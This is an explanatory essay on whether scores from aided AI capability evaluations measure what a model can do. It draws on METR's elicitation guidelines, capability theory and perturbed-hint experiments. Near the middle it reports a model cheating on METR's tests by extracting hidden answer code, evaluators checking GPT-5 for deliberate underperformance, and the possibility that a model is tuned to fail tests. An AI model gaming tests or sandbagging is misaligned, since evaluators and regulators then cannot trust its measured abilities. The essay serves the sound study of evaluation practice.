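# Elicitation versus capability: whether giving a language model help on hard subtasks measures what it can do

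## What evaluators mean by capability, elicitation and help

A capability evaluation is a test of how well an AI model performs a kind of task. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a long task by themselves. If a model gets stuck early in the task, the evaluator learns nothing about the later parts. Evaluators therefore often help the model past the part it fails by giving it a hint, a list of steps, better software or the finished step. They then score the rest of the task, but they disagree about what that score measures.

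Consider an invented task with three steps. An agent has to find a password that someone left on a computer network, exploit a flaw in a program to gain an administrator's rights, and then read a protected file. It passes the first step 90% of the time. When it reaches the second it passes 2% of the time, and when it reaches the third, 80%. It cannot skip a step, so its success rate on the whole task is the product of the three:

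0.90 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0144, or 1.44%

Now suppose the evaluator supplies the second step by giving the agent the administrator's rights whenever it gets that far. The success rate is then the product of the other two rates, 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. This assumes that help with one step doesn't change the success rates on the others, which may not hold in real tasks. In a thousand runs, the agent succeeds about 14 times without the help and about 720 times with it. The model is the same in both cases, which raises the question of which figure measures what it can do.

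### The basic terms

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". From here on, "capability" means what a model can do reliably under a stated range of conditions, not what it did in one test. A model can therefore succeed once in seventy tries without having a capability, or fail once with a broken tool despite having it.

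Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show an ability, through prompts, tools, more attempts, more computing time or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as work to "unlock or enhance" a model's abilities after training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the same two verbs. Unlocking an ability uncovers something that was already there, while enhancing it adds to it, so a definition that allows either doesn't establish which happened in a given test. The network also notes that elicitation need not aim at the most a model could ever do. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use should elicit to that level.

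A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. Some researchers, including Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call it a harness. A subtask is a part of a task with its own question and its own test of success. For example, gaining administrator rights is a subtask because an evaluator can ask the agent to do only that, then check whether it has those rights.

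The unaided score is the success rate on the whole task with no task-specific help, here 1.44%. The aided score is the success rate on the whole task, or on the rest of it, when the evaluator supplies some task-specific help, here 72%. A score still counts as unaided if the agent has a scaffold, a browser and a long time limit, provided that nobody designed any of these for that particular task.

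Evaluators can also give help by accident. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network "without human help" in every run they completed. The news site Thesis9 adds in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that a set-up error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which is task-specific help even though nobody meant to give it. The result is still a large advance, but it can be called unaided only as far as someone has checked the set-up.

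### Kinds of help, sorted by who does the work

Evaluators can usefully classify help by who ends up doing the part of the task the model was failing. This ranges from the model doing all of it to the evaluator doing all of it. Further training is hard to place on this scale.

| Help | Example in the three-step task | Who does the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the test | The evaluator fixes a command line that cuts off long commands | The model |
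| General tools and more attempts | The agent gets a web browser, and twelve tries instead of one | The model |
| A list of subtasks without answers | The instructions name the three steps in order | The model, to a plan the evaluator made |
| Hints | The evaluator tells the agent which program has the flaw | The model and the evaluator share it |
| An expert's choice among attempts | The model writes ten attacks and an expert picks the one that works | The model produces it, the expert recognises it |
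| A finished subtask | The evaluator hands over the administrator's rights | The evaluator |
| Further training | The evaluator trains the model on similar attacks, then tests it alone | The model, after training has changed it |

Repairs are the least controversial kind of help. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in March 2024 that call the failures they fix "spurious". Its examples include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits an answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. METR advises fixing all of these by correcting the fault and rerunning the task, patching over the failure and letting the agent continue from that point, or counting the run as a success. Zhu and colleagues describe a fault that is easier to miss, in which a model writes a tool command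 with one stray comma. A strict scaffold records a failed command, while a more lenient one reads it correctly and continues, so the same output can end in failure or success depending on the scaffold.

METR also offers a test for deciding which failures to repair. A missing fact, such as today's date or how the tools work, is a spurious problem if the evaluator could fix it by adding the same text to the prompt for every task. If the missing fact or hint is relevant to only one task, METR calls the failure "real". Under METR's recommendations, evaluators may try to fix real failures beforehand on a separate set of practice tasks, but should not fix any that appear in the final test. This distinction is sensible, though METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expects. The distinction is also sometimes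 unclear. If human test-takers relied on information that the agent had no way to get, METR considers this a fault in the task that should be repaired. Supplying that information makes the task easier, and an evaluator could mistake it for a hint.

A 2% score on the three-step task could reflect either of METR's two kinds of failure, spurious or real. If the model refuses 98% of the time to attack a program, the failure is spurious and a little training would probably remove it. If it tries every time but misunderstands the flaw, the failure is real. Evaluators have to read the records of the runs to tell which it is.

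The model also does the work itself when it is given general tools and extra attempts, but these can change its score a lot. OpenAI's 2025 safety report on the models o3 and o4-mini often gives pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 1.44% of the time has a pass@12 of 16%, and after 48 attempts its chance of at least one success is about even. For an attacker who can easily try again, that may be the more relevant figure, provided there is a way to recognise a success. It is clear when a protected file has opened, but not which of fifty plans for a laboratory experiment is the good one.

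This is why an expert's choice among the model's attempts needs its own row. The AI Security Institute lists "generating multiple candidate responses and then choosing the best one" among ordinary elicitation methods, and that classification fits when the model or a simple program chooses. But an expert who already knows the answer brings knowledge that the model may lack. Suppose the agent produces ten independent candidates for the second step and the expert always recognizes a correct one. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, which raises success on the whole task from 1.44% to about 13%. With a hundred candidates, success on the whole task rises to about 62%. The model still writes the whole attack, but most of the improvement depends on how many candidates the expert reads.

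OpenAI's report also covers both hints and finished work. OpenAI built a simulated network of a small online shop and tested the models on it in three ways: with only the goal and a key to the first machine, with a rough plan for reaching the goal, and with part of the code for solving it. Even the rough plan gave more than a list of subtasks, because it identified which components of the network mattered and roughly what order to take them in. OpenAI says the exercise was meant to measure whether a model could make a plan, exploit weaknesses and chain the exploits together. Both the plan and the code therefore supplied some of what the test was meant to measure, the code more than the plan.

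Further training is hard to classify in this way. The trained model takes the test without help, so in one sense it does everything, but it is not quite the same model that failed. METR recommends at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, partly because a thief or a company's own staff could train the model further, and an evaluator who wants to know the risk has to allow for that. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that these companies keep versions of their models with reduced safety restrictions for testing only, and may train them further in the dangerous skill itself. The term "elicitation" covers both training a model to stop refusing and training it to attack programs, which are very different interventions. METR says that nobody should train a model on solutions to the test tasks, since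 a high score might then show only that the model had memorised them.

### What depends on the answer

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), drawing on work by Burden and colleagues, notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use them to decide whether it can take over a task. Overestimating or underestimating a system's capability is therefore harmful.

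If a score is too low, evaluators can miss a danger. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who tests a model with a plain prompt may therefore see much weaker performance than a skilled user will get a few weeks after release. METR also raises the possibility that a developer might deliberately adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while it keeps most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that harder.

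A score that is too high causes different problems. A company that buys the three-step agent because of its 72% score, but has nobody to supply the second step, will see it succeed about once in seventy runs. A regulator who takes the same score to mean that the model can break into networks alone may restrict a model that cannot. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must weigh the risk of unnecessary rules against the risk of leaving serious harm unchecked. Misreading an aided score can lead them to either mistake. The International Network also warns that an evaluator who tunes prompts on the same questions used for the final score may fit the set-up to those questions, producing a result that does not carry over to others. It recommends using entirely separate questions for tuning and scoring.

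The Frontier Model Forum considers missing a harmful ability worse than running another test. This is persuasive if wrongly crediting a model with an ability leads only to another test, but less so if it delays a release or leads a customer to trust a product that does not work. The forum also suggests using enough elicitation to match what a realistic adversary could achieve with the resources available. For the three-step task, evaluators would need to ask who would do the second step outside the test. A criminal group with one good programmer might manage it, but a lone beginner probably would not.

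None of OpenAI's models solved the simulated shop unaided or with the rough plan. Given part of the solution code, o3 and o4-mini solved it with what the company called "reasonably high accuracy". OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity risk, because neither could solve the simulated networks without that code and neither did well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles. In effect, the company used the unaided score to measure autonomous ability and the aided score to measure how much help the models still needed. Someone who used the aided score to measure ability would have seen the same results as a warning.

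There are three ways to interpret such scores. The first is that help reveals an ability the model already has, so the 72% shows what the model can do once an obstacle is removed. The second is that help completes part of the task, so whoever supplied the second step deserves some of the credit for the 72%. The third is that a score describes a model under particular test conditions, so 1.44% and 72% are both correct measurements of different things.

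## The view that help reveals an ability the model already has

The idea that a test can fail to bring out an ability is older than language models. It comes from linguistics, and psychologists have since used it to study infants and animals.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965) separated a speaker's competence, meaning knowledge of the language, from performance, meaning how the speaker uses it. Linguistic theory, as Chomsky described it, deals with an ideal speaker who never forgets, gets distracted or slips. Real speakers do all of these things, so their speech depends on more than competence, and one ungrammatical sentence doesn't show that a speaker lacks the rule it breaks.

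In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate the verb, but one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks the knowledge. To find out which kind of failure they are seeing, researchers can remove the suspected constraint and test again.

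Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, apparently in surprise. The new test let them show what they expected without using their hands or being taught anything about gravity.

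Firestone also describes a case in which removing a constraint did not reveal the ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Removing a constraint can therefore provide evidence against an ability as well as for it, so it tests for the ability rather than just excusing failure.

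### What gets in a language model's way

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapted the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions, so that nobody has to decide whether a model "knows" anything. They complain that AI researchers mostly apply the distinction in one direction, readily suspecting that a model passed a test by some trick but seldom considering that it failed for a reason unrelated to the ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which people expect near-perfect grammar from a network before crediting it with competence but forgive human slips. The paper also allows that human errors should count if human performance is closer to human competence than linguists assume.

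Sometimes the obstacle is a task demand, a difficulty in the test that is not part of the ability under study. Millière and Rathkopf cite Hu and Frank, who found that models often do better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when they ask the models which sentence is better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from tests of whether a model can track someone else's false belief. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.

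Unequal instructions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in heavily nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

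A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Many problems take several steps in order, which a model can't carry out if it has to answer immediately. Models that write out the intermediate steps often succeed. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a model built by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal computation any number of times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, then has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model rated "jars" the more likely missing word after a few repetitions, but "glow sticks" after more. One sentence is weak evidence, but the model's results on reasoning benchmarks also improved with extra repetitions. This is about the cleanest evidence that help reveals an ability the model already has, because the researchers added only computing time.

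Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Inside the networks, they found that a general method for doing the sums had formed while memorised answers were still spoiling the results on new sums. Scores improved only after further training removed the memorised answers. The researchers could therefore observe the ability before it appeared in the test scores, though modular addition is far simpler than most things evaluators worry about.

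Millière and Rathkopf count something as a mere obstacle only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. People can disagree about whether the second condition is met. Webb and colleagues showed that language models match or beat the average person at analogy puzzles, such as continuing a pattern of letters. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Whether the tool reveals the ability or adds to it depends on whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, which more test scores won't settle.

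### The orthodox analysis

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, put the idea into a definition. They call it the orthodox analysis and suggest that most people who work in machine learning rely on it, although they themselves propose a stricter one. In plain terms:

A model can do X if, and only if, there is some set of conditions in which it reliably does X.

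Their running example is Kevin, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may do badly in a poorly lit room, but he still has the ability. For a language model, the equivalent of the lighting includes the prompt, the method for choosing each word, and the software around the model.

The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. A program that strings words together at random could produce any correct answer by chance, but nobody would say it can answer questions. In the three-step task, the agent's unaided score of 1.44% would fail any ordinary standard of reliability, while its aided score of 72% might pass.

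The word "some" matters more, because it means that one good set of conditions is enough to establish that a model can do a task. Failure under fifty sets doesn't establish that the model can't do it, since the fifty-first might work. An evaluator who accepts the orthodox analysis can therefore give a firm yes but only a provisional no, and always has a reason to keep trying after a failure.

Harding and Sharadin treat a model that has been trained further as a new model, so its success is not literally the original's. But if the further training took very little computing compared with the original training, they count that success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. Inferring an existing ability from later success seems reasonable for a model that has merely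 learned to refuse, but the inference is weaker for a model that learns a specialised technique from a few good examples, since a small amount of training can also teach something new.

### METR's rules for repairing a test

METR's 2024 guidelines apply much the same idea to safety testing. Evaluators may repair spurious failures in the final test, but not real ones. A failure is spurious only if it is unrelated to the model's underlying capability and can be repaired with a bug fix, a little training or some work on the scaffold. The same repair must also work for almost every other kind of task.

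Bad habits, such as giving up early or waiting for a human to confirm a step, are the difficult case. METR expects an attentive person with no expertise in the subject to be able to spot and correct a spurious habit. The model should also make the same mistake repeatedly, mostly in the same direction. A little training could probably correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but one that overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others is probably just judging them badly.

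Other failures are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on the next task. METR calls these failures "tradeoffs". The evaluator may either fix them during the test, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures.

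METR allows repairs because it wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. An evaluator who counts a run with a spurious failure as a success is in effect predicting that someone could remove the failure with little work. Such predictions can be wrong, so the guidelines suggest having another team try to raise the score substantially, or later comparing the projected performance with what agents built on the model achieve.

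### Why a weak test understates risk

Once a company releases a model, users will try many prompts and tools, and METR considers it hard to put an upper limit on what they might find. If an evaluator reports the result of a test without help as the model's limit, the company may release a model that becomes dangerous a few months later without anyone changing its weights.

For this reason METR's example protocol, which accompanies the guidelines, adds a safety margin. The evaluator measures the model, adjusts the score upward for the improvement that later elicitation or further training might bring, and compares the adjusted score with a danger threshold. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, each level four times as long as the one before, and adds up the agent's success rates across the levels. If the total is L, the agent's "horizon" in hours is

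H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two. Its total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If better tools later add ten percentage points at each of the five hardest levels, the total rises to 3.84 and the horizon doubles to about 3.4 hours. If the threshold were three hours, an evaluator who left out the margin would have approved a model that would later cross it.

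Nobody knows exactly how large the margin should be. METR regards a month of unsuccessful effort by a developer's own team as moderately good evidence that no one else will get huge gains without much work. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may make the same gains easy later.

The safety argument is a convincing reason to try hard to elicit a model's abilities and to leave a margin. It is weaker support for the claim that the model already had those abilities. The margin covers abilities that a thief's training would uncover as well as ones it would create, and the difference hardly matters to someone worried about what a thief could make a stolen model do.

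### How much elicitation has changed scores

METR tried to estimate the margin in an early study of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The agents attempted 195 fairly easy tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult science questions. The researchers first compared successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold to see the effect of OpenAI's training after the initial run. They then kept the June 2023 version fixed and gave the agent better prompts and more tools. In the most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

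| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 version, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 version, all of METR's improvements | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent. METR's own improvements added only eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a model competently trained to act as an agent is hard to improve dramatically and easier to weaken by accident. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

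The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and they were uncertain even then. The researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% may be too low. They kept some task families only after an agent had shown some success on them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. They also could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried, which may have understated the gain. The large gain came from training, so it supports the first view only if that training mostly brought out what the raw model had already learned, which the study was not designed to test.

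More recent work suggests that the choice of scaffold can matter less than critics expect. METR (2026) compared its general scaffolds with two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR recalculated the differences on many random resamplings of the data to see how far chance could explain them. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamplings with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Allowing Claude Code four times as much computation barely changed its result.

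If a model has a stable underlying ability, different competent scaffolds should give similar scores, and in this comparison they did. But the commercial scaffolds were built for work alongside a person, so neither performed as well here as it could have. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also had preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 did better in the simpler of its two general scaffolds and GPT-5 in the more complicated one, so the best conditions may differ between models.

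### Current practice

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group still follows the 2024 outline. Its staff choose a scaffold and deal with spurious failures on a small practice set, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. They then check whether the model had enough computing budget and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

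Evaluators now also want to know whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR judged that the model was probably not doing so. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. This helps, but part of the evidence for good elicitation then comes from the company whose model is being tested.

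In June 2026, cheating complicated METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer, which showed some ability, but not the one METR wanted to measure. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting cheating as success gave more than 270. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge the model's abilities.

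### Which kinds of help the view excludes

Taken literally, the orthodox analysis counts far too much as ability. Harding and Sharadin treat any rule for turning a question into a prompt as part of the conditions, so an evaluator could write a rule that works out each sum in advance and tells the model to output the result. The model would then answer every addition problem correctly and count as able to add, although it had only copied the answers. To avoid this, Harding and Sharadin count only conditions in which the model is, in a loose sense, trying to do the task.

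METR excludes help that applies too narrowly, such as hints for a single task. The evaluator drops a task if there is specific evidence that the model has memorised a solution, such as long passages copied word for word, and that this raised the score significantly. A surprisingly high score is not enough by itself, because an evaluator who wanted a low result could then discard every success as suspicious.

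Millière and Rathkopf would exclude help that supplies part of the ability itself. Their rule and METR's often agree, but they can disagree. A calculator is useful for many tasks, so it might pass METR's test, yet in a test of mental arithmetic it would do the calculations the evaluator wanted the model to do. Lampinen's example sentences were useful for only one kind of grammar test, but they showed the models what to do without giving away the answers. Millière and Rathkopf's rule seems better for deciding whether help reveals an ability, because it depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. METR's rule is easier to apply consistently, which matters when a company would like a particular result.

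In the three-step task, both rules allow the evaluator to repair the command line, but neither allows a second step finished by the evaluator to count as the agent's own. So a careful supporter of the first view can't claim that the agent has a hidden ability to complete the whole task 72% of the time. But the help does give a more precise estimate of how often the agent succeeds at the third step, reading the protected file. In a thousand unaided runs, only about 18 reach that step, so the estimate of the 80% success rate has a margin of roughly 18 percentage points either way. If the evaluator gives the agent administrator's rights, about 900 runs reach it, and the margin shrinks to less than three points. Provided that the help doesn't change how the agent behaves afterwards, the agent was just as good at reading the file without help, but rarely reached that step.

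## The view that help does part of the work

On the second view, a success that depends on help is at least partly the helper's. In the three-step task, the agent reads the protected file by itself, but only after the evaluator gives it administrator's rights, so the 72% is not due to the agent alone.

The clearest case is a prompt that contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. People disagree about cases where the evaluator gives less help, such as a general method or a similar solved problem. The model then has more to do, but the evaluator still supplied part of what it needed.

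### Revealing an ability or inducing one

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) make this argument about help in general. They treat even the simplest use of a language model as a system consisting of the model and an "elicitation protocol", meaning the prompt or further training the evaluator applies. Language models learn quickly from what they are given, so a well-designed protocol can teach a model something during the test. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell whether the protocol revealed an ability or induced a new one. If it induced one, an evaluator who credits the model with that ability overestimates it.

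They say, for example, that a model that can add will also multiply if the prompt explains and demonstrates at length how to do it. They cite *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022), which tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, without training it further. The prompts solved a few problems in complete detail, showing where every digit and carry came from. After three example additions with answers of up to five digits, Codex added correctly almost every time, even when the answer had nineteen digits. In multiplication, the detailed prompt cut errors to about a fifth of what the best existing prompts produced.

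To check whether Codex was using the method in the prompt, Zhou and colleagues also put mistakes into the additions. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps were wrong, and to nearly zero when all of them were. Codex could already do some addition from ordinary examples, so the faulty prompt overrode an ability it had. By contrast, Min and colleagues had found that with plainer prompts that only list questions and answers, models did not need the answers to match the questions. Wrong answers can't have taught the models the task, so the examples presumably just showed them which task to do.

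A useful check is to put errors in the help on purpose. If the model improves just as much with the wrong content, the help is probably revealing an ability the model already had. If the errors turn up in the model's answers, the model is taking part of those answers from the help.

Multiplication is a less clear case of teaching than Anwar and colleagues suggest. Without any examples, Codex could already multiply a one-digit number by a number of up to three digits, and its accuracy dropped sharply only beyond that. Zhou and colleagues built on this skill with a prompt that split longer numbers into groups of up to three digits. Codex then multiplied the groups and added the results. Neither "revealed" nor "induced" describes this result very well, because the researchers supplied the plan but Codex could already do the small multiplications.

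### Dividing the credit

The same problem arises when a model works with tools, or with a program that checks its answers. Anwar and colleagues cite *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly and colleagues, 2023), a study of graph colouring in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. An outside program checked each attempt and either told the model to try again, pointed out the first mistake, or listed every mistake. None of this feedback worked much better than having GPT-4 produce several colourings and having the program pick out a correct one. The content of the feedback therefore mattered less than having several attempts and a reliable check. GPT-4 still produced every colouring, but much of the improvement depended on the program recognising a correct one.

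Anwar and colleagues suggest that game theory might help to divide the credit, and mention the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing out what a team achieves. It considers every order in which the members could join, and gives each member the average of what they add. They leave open whether it suits language models. The three-step task shows a difficulty with it. The agent alone succeeds 1.44% of the time, and the agent and evaluator together succeed 72% of the time. Suppose the evaluator can do only the second step, and so never completes the task alone. The shares are then:

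Agent: (1.44 + 72) / 2 = 36.72 points

Evaluator: (0 + 70.56) / 2 = 35.28 points

Now suppose the evaluator is an expert who could have completed the whole task alone 72% of the time. The agent adds 1.44 points if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share falls to 0.72 points even though it did exactly the same work. The Shapley value may be a fair way to pay a team, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do because it also depends on what the evaluator could have done.

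### Success by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin object to the orthodox analysis, under which reliable success in some set of conditions is enough for an ability. They argue that a model can succeed by coincidence, and that any account of capability must explain why such successes don't count.

One of their cases is a model, which they call UNIFORM, that picks its output at random. Even if it passed a test by luck, its answers would not depend on the questions.

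In another case, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is correct. It would be right every time the user asked this question, so its success is hardly luck. But it would also reply 57 to 40 + 40, so it is following an instruction rather than adding. Real models have succeeded in similar ways. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its performance fell on sentences for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

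Harding and Sharadin deal with these cases by adding a condition to the orthodox analysis. In plain terms:

A model can do X if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X.

They call this the conditional analysis, and use "trying" to do X as shorthand for it, without claiming that the model has intentions. They also offer a behavioural test for trying, which is that the output should change when the problem changes but not when only the wording does. A model that is adding should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but it fails the second part because its answer will probably change if the user writes "plus"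 instead of the plus sign.

The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and calculates the success rate on the rest. This method can account for some kinds of help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples in a prompt make a model more likely to try the intended task, while asking it to write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Giving the model a finished subtask does neither. In the three-step task, the agent that receives administrator's rights produces no output for the second step, so the evaluator has nothing to test.

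Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. Some tasks, such as translation, don't allow a harmless change of wording, because almost any change to the sentence alters the correct answer. The test also can't distinguish between two processes that would always give the same outputs, so researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

### When the hint is out of date

The same behavioural test also works for partial help. The evaluator supplies a hint, alters the problem so that the hint no longer fits, and sees which of the two the model follows. Here are two hints for 23 + 34:

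| Hint | Altered problem | Answer if the model follows the hint | Answer if it follows the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is 57 | 24 + 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Add the ones, add the tens, and write the two results side by side | 27 + 34 | 511 | 61 |

The change to the problem has to make the hint give a wrong answer. Changing 23 to 24 exposes a model that copies the first hint, but the method in the second hint still gives the right answer, 58. That method fails only when the ones digits add up to ten or more, as they do if 23 is changed to 27. A model that then gives the right answer, 61, has done more than follow the method, which is much better evidence that it can add.

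In the three-step task, the evaluator might give a hint naming the program with the flaw, then repair that program and put a similar flaw in another. An agent that can find flaws should move on to other programs, while one that depended on the hint may spend its whole budget on the repaired one. The evaluator should also run the altered task without a hint, in case the change made it harder.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a large version of this test in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 difficult problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The original method still worked on one version but not on the other. The researchers gave models the altered problems alone, with the original problem and its solution, or with an unrelated solved problem from the same branch of mathematics.

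| Model and type of alteration | No example | Unrelated solved problem | Original solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old method works | 58.4% | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old method fails | 38.7% | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| o1-mini, old method works | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| o1-mini, old method fails | 78.5% | 76.0% | 78.5% |

Both models are now well out of date, but the comparison is still good evidence for the second view. When the old method worked, the original solution raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 25 points. An unrelated solution raised it by only 4, so about 21 of the 25 points came from the particular method the researchers had supplied.

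When the old method did not work, the old solution still helped on balance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 57 problems that it had failed without help, perhaps because the old solutions contained some useful mathematics, but it also failed 27 of the 108 that it had solved without help. o1-mini gained 24 problems and lost 24, so an evaluator who looked only at its score would miss the effect of the hints.

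Some of these changes are probably due to chance. In repeated trials without help, o1-mini solved one of the altered problems only 75% of the time, so a second run would have changed some results anyway. A model can also mistake an altered problem for the original without a hint. One original problem asks for the chance that three people picked at random from ten around a table are sitting together, which is 1/12. The altered version also requires the second person picked to sit between the other two, which makes the chance 1/36. Without a hint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the altered version wrong in ten of twenty trials, and about three of those errors came from treating it as the original. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model makes this mistake without the hint before they blame the hint for it.

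Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did the reverse, keeping the problem the same and making the help worse. They gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a school arithmetic problem, either correct or with one wrong calculation. The wrong calculation lowered average accuracy from 96% to 78%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2, but did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

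In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash identified a similar mistake as a typo and calculated the correct figure. GPT-4o-mini solved 98% of the problems when the first part was correct, so it could presumably have added 42 and 14 correctly. A model that answers correctly despite a bad hint almost certainly did the work itself. When a model follows the hint, the hint determined its answer, but this doesn't show that the model needed help. It may have relied on the hint, which is often reasonable, even though it could have solved the problem alone.

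### Using help as an ability

One reply to the second view is that people use help too. Engineers look up formulas, and a pupil who multiplies by following a method on the blackboard is still multiplying. Zhou and colleagues compare their prompts to how children learn arithmetic at school. It seems unfair to count this as ability in people but not in a model.

Using help well also takes skill, and some models are better at it than others. On Huang and colleagues' problems where the old method still worked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58% without examples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 52%. Giving both models the same original solutions as examples raised Claude's score by 25 points and Qwen's by only 5. The help was identical, so the difference must come from the models. Correcting a faulty partial solution, as Gemini 3 Flash did, also takes skill.

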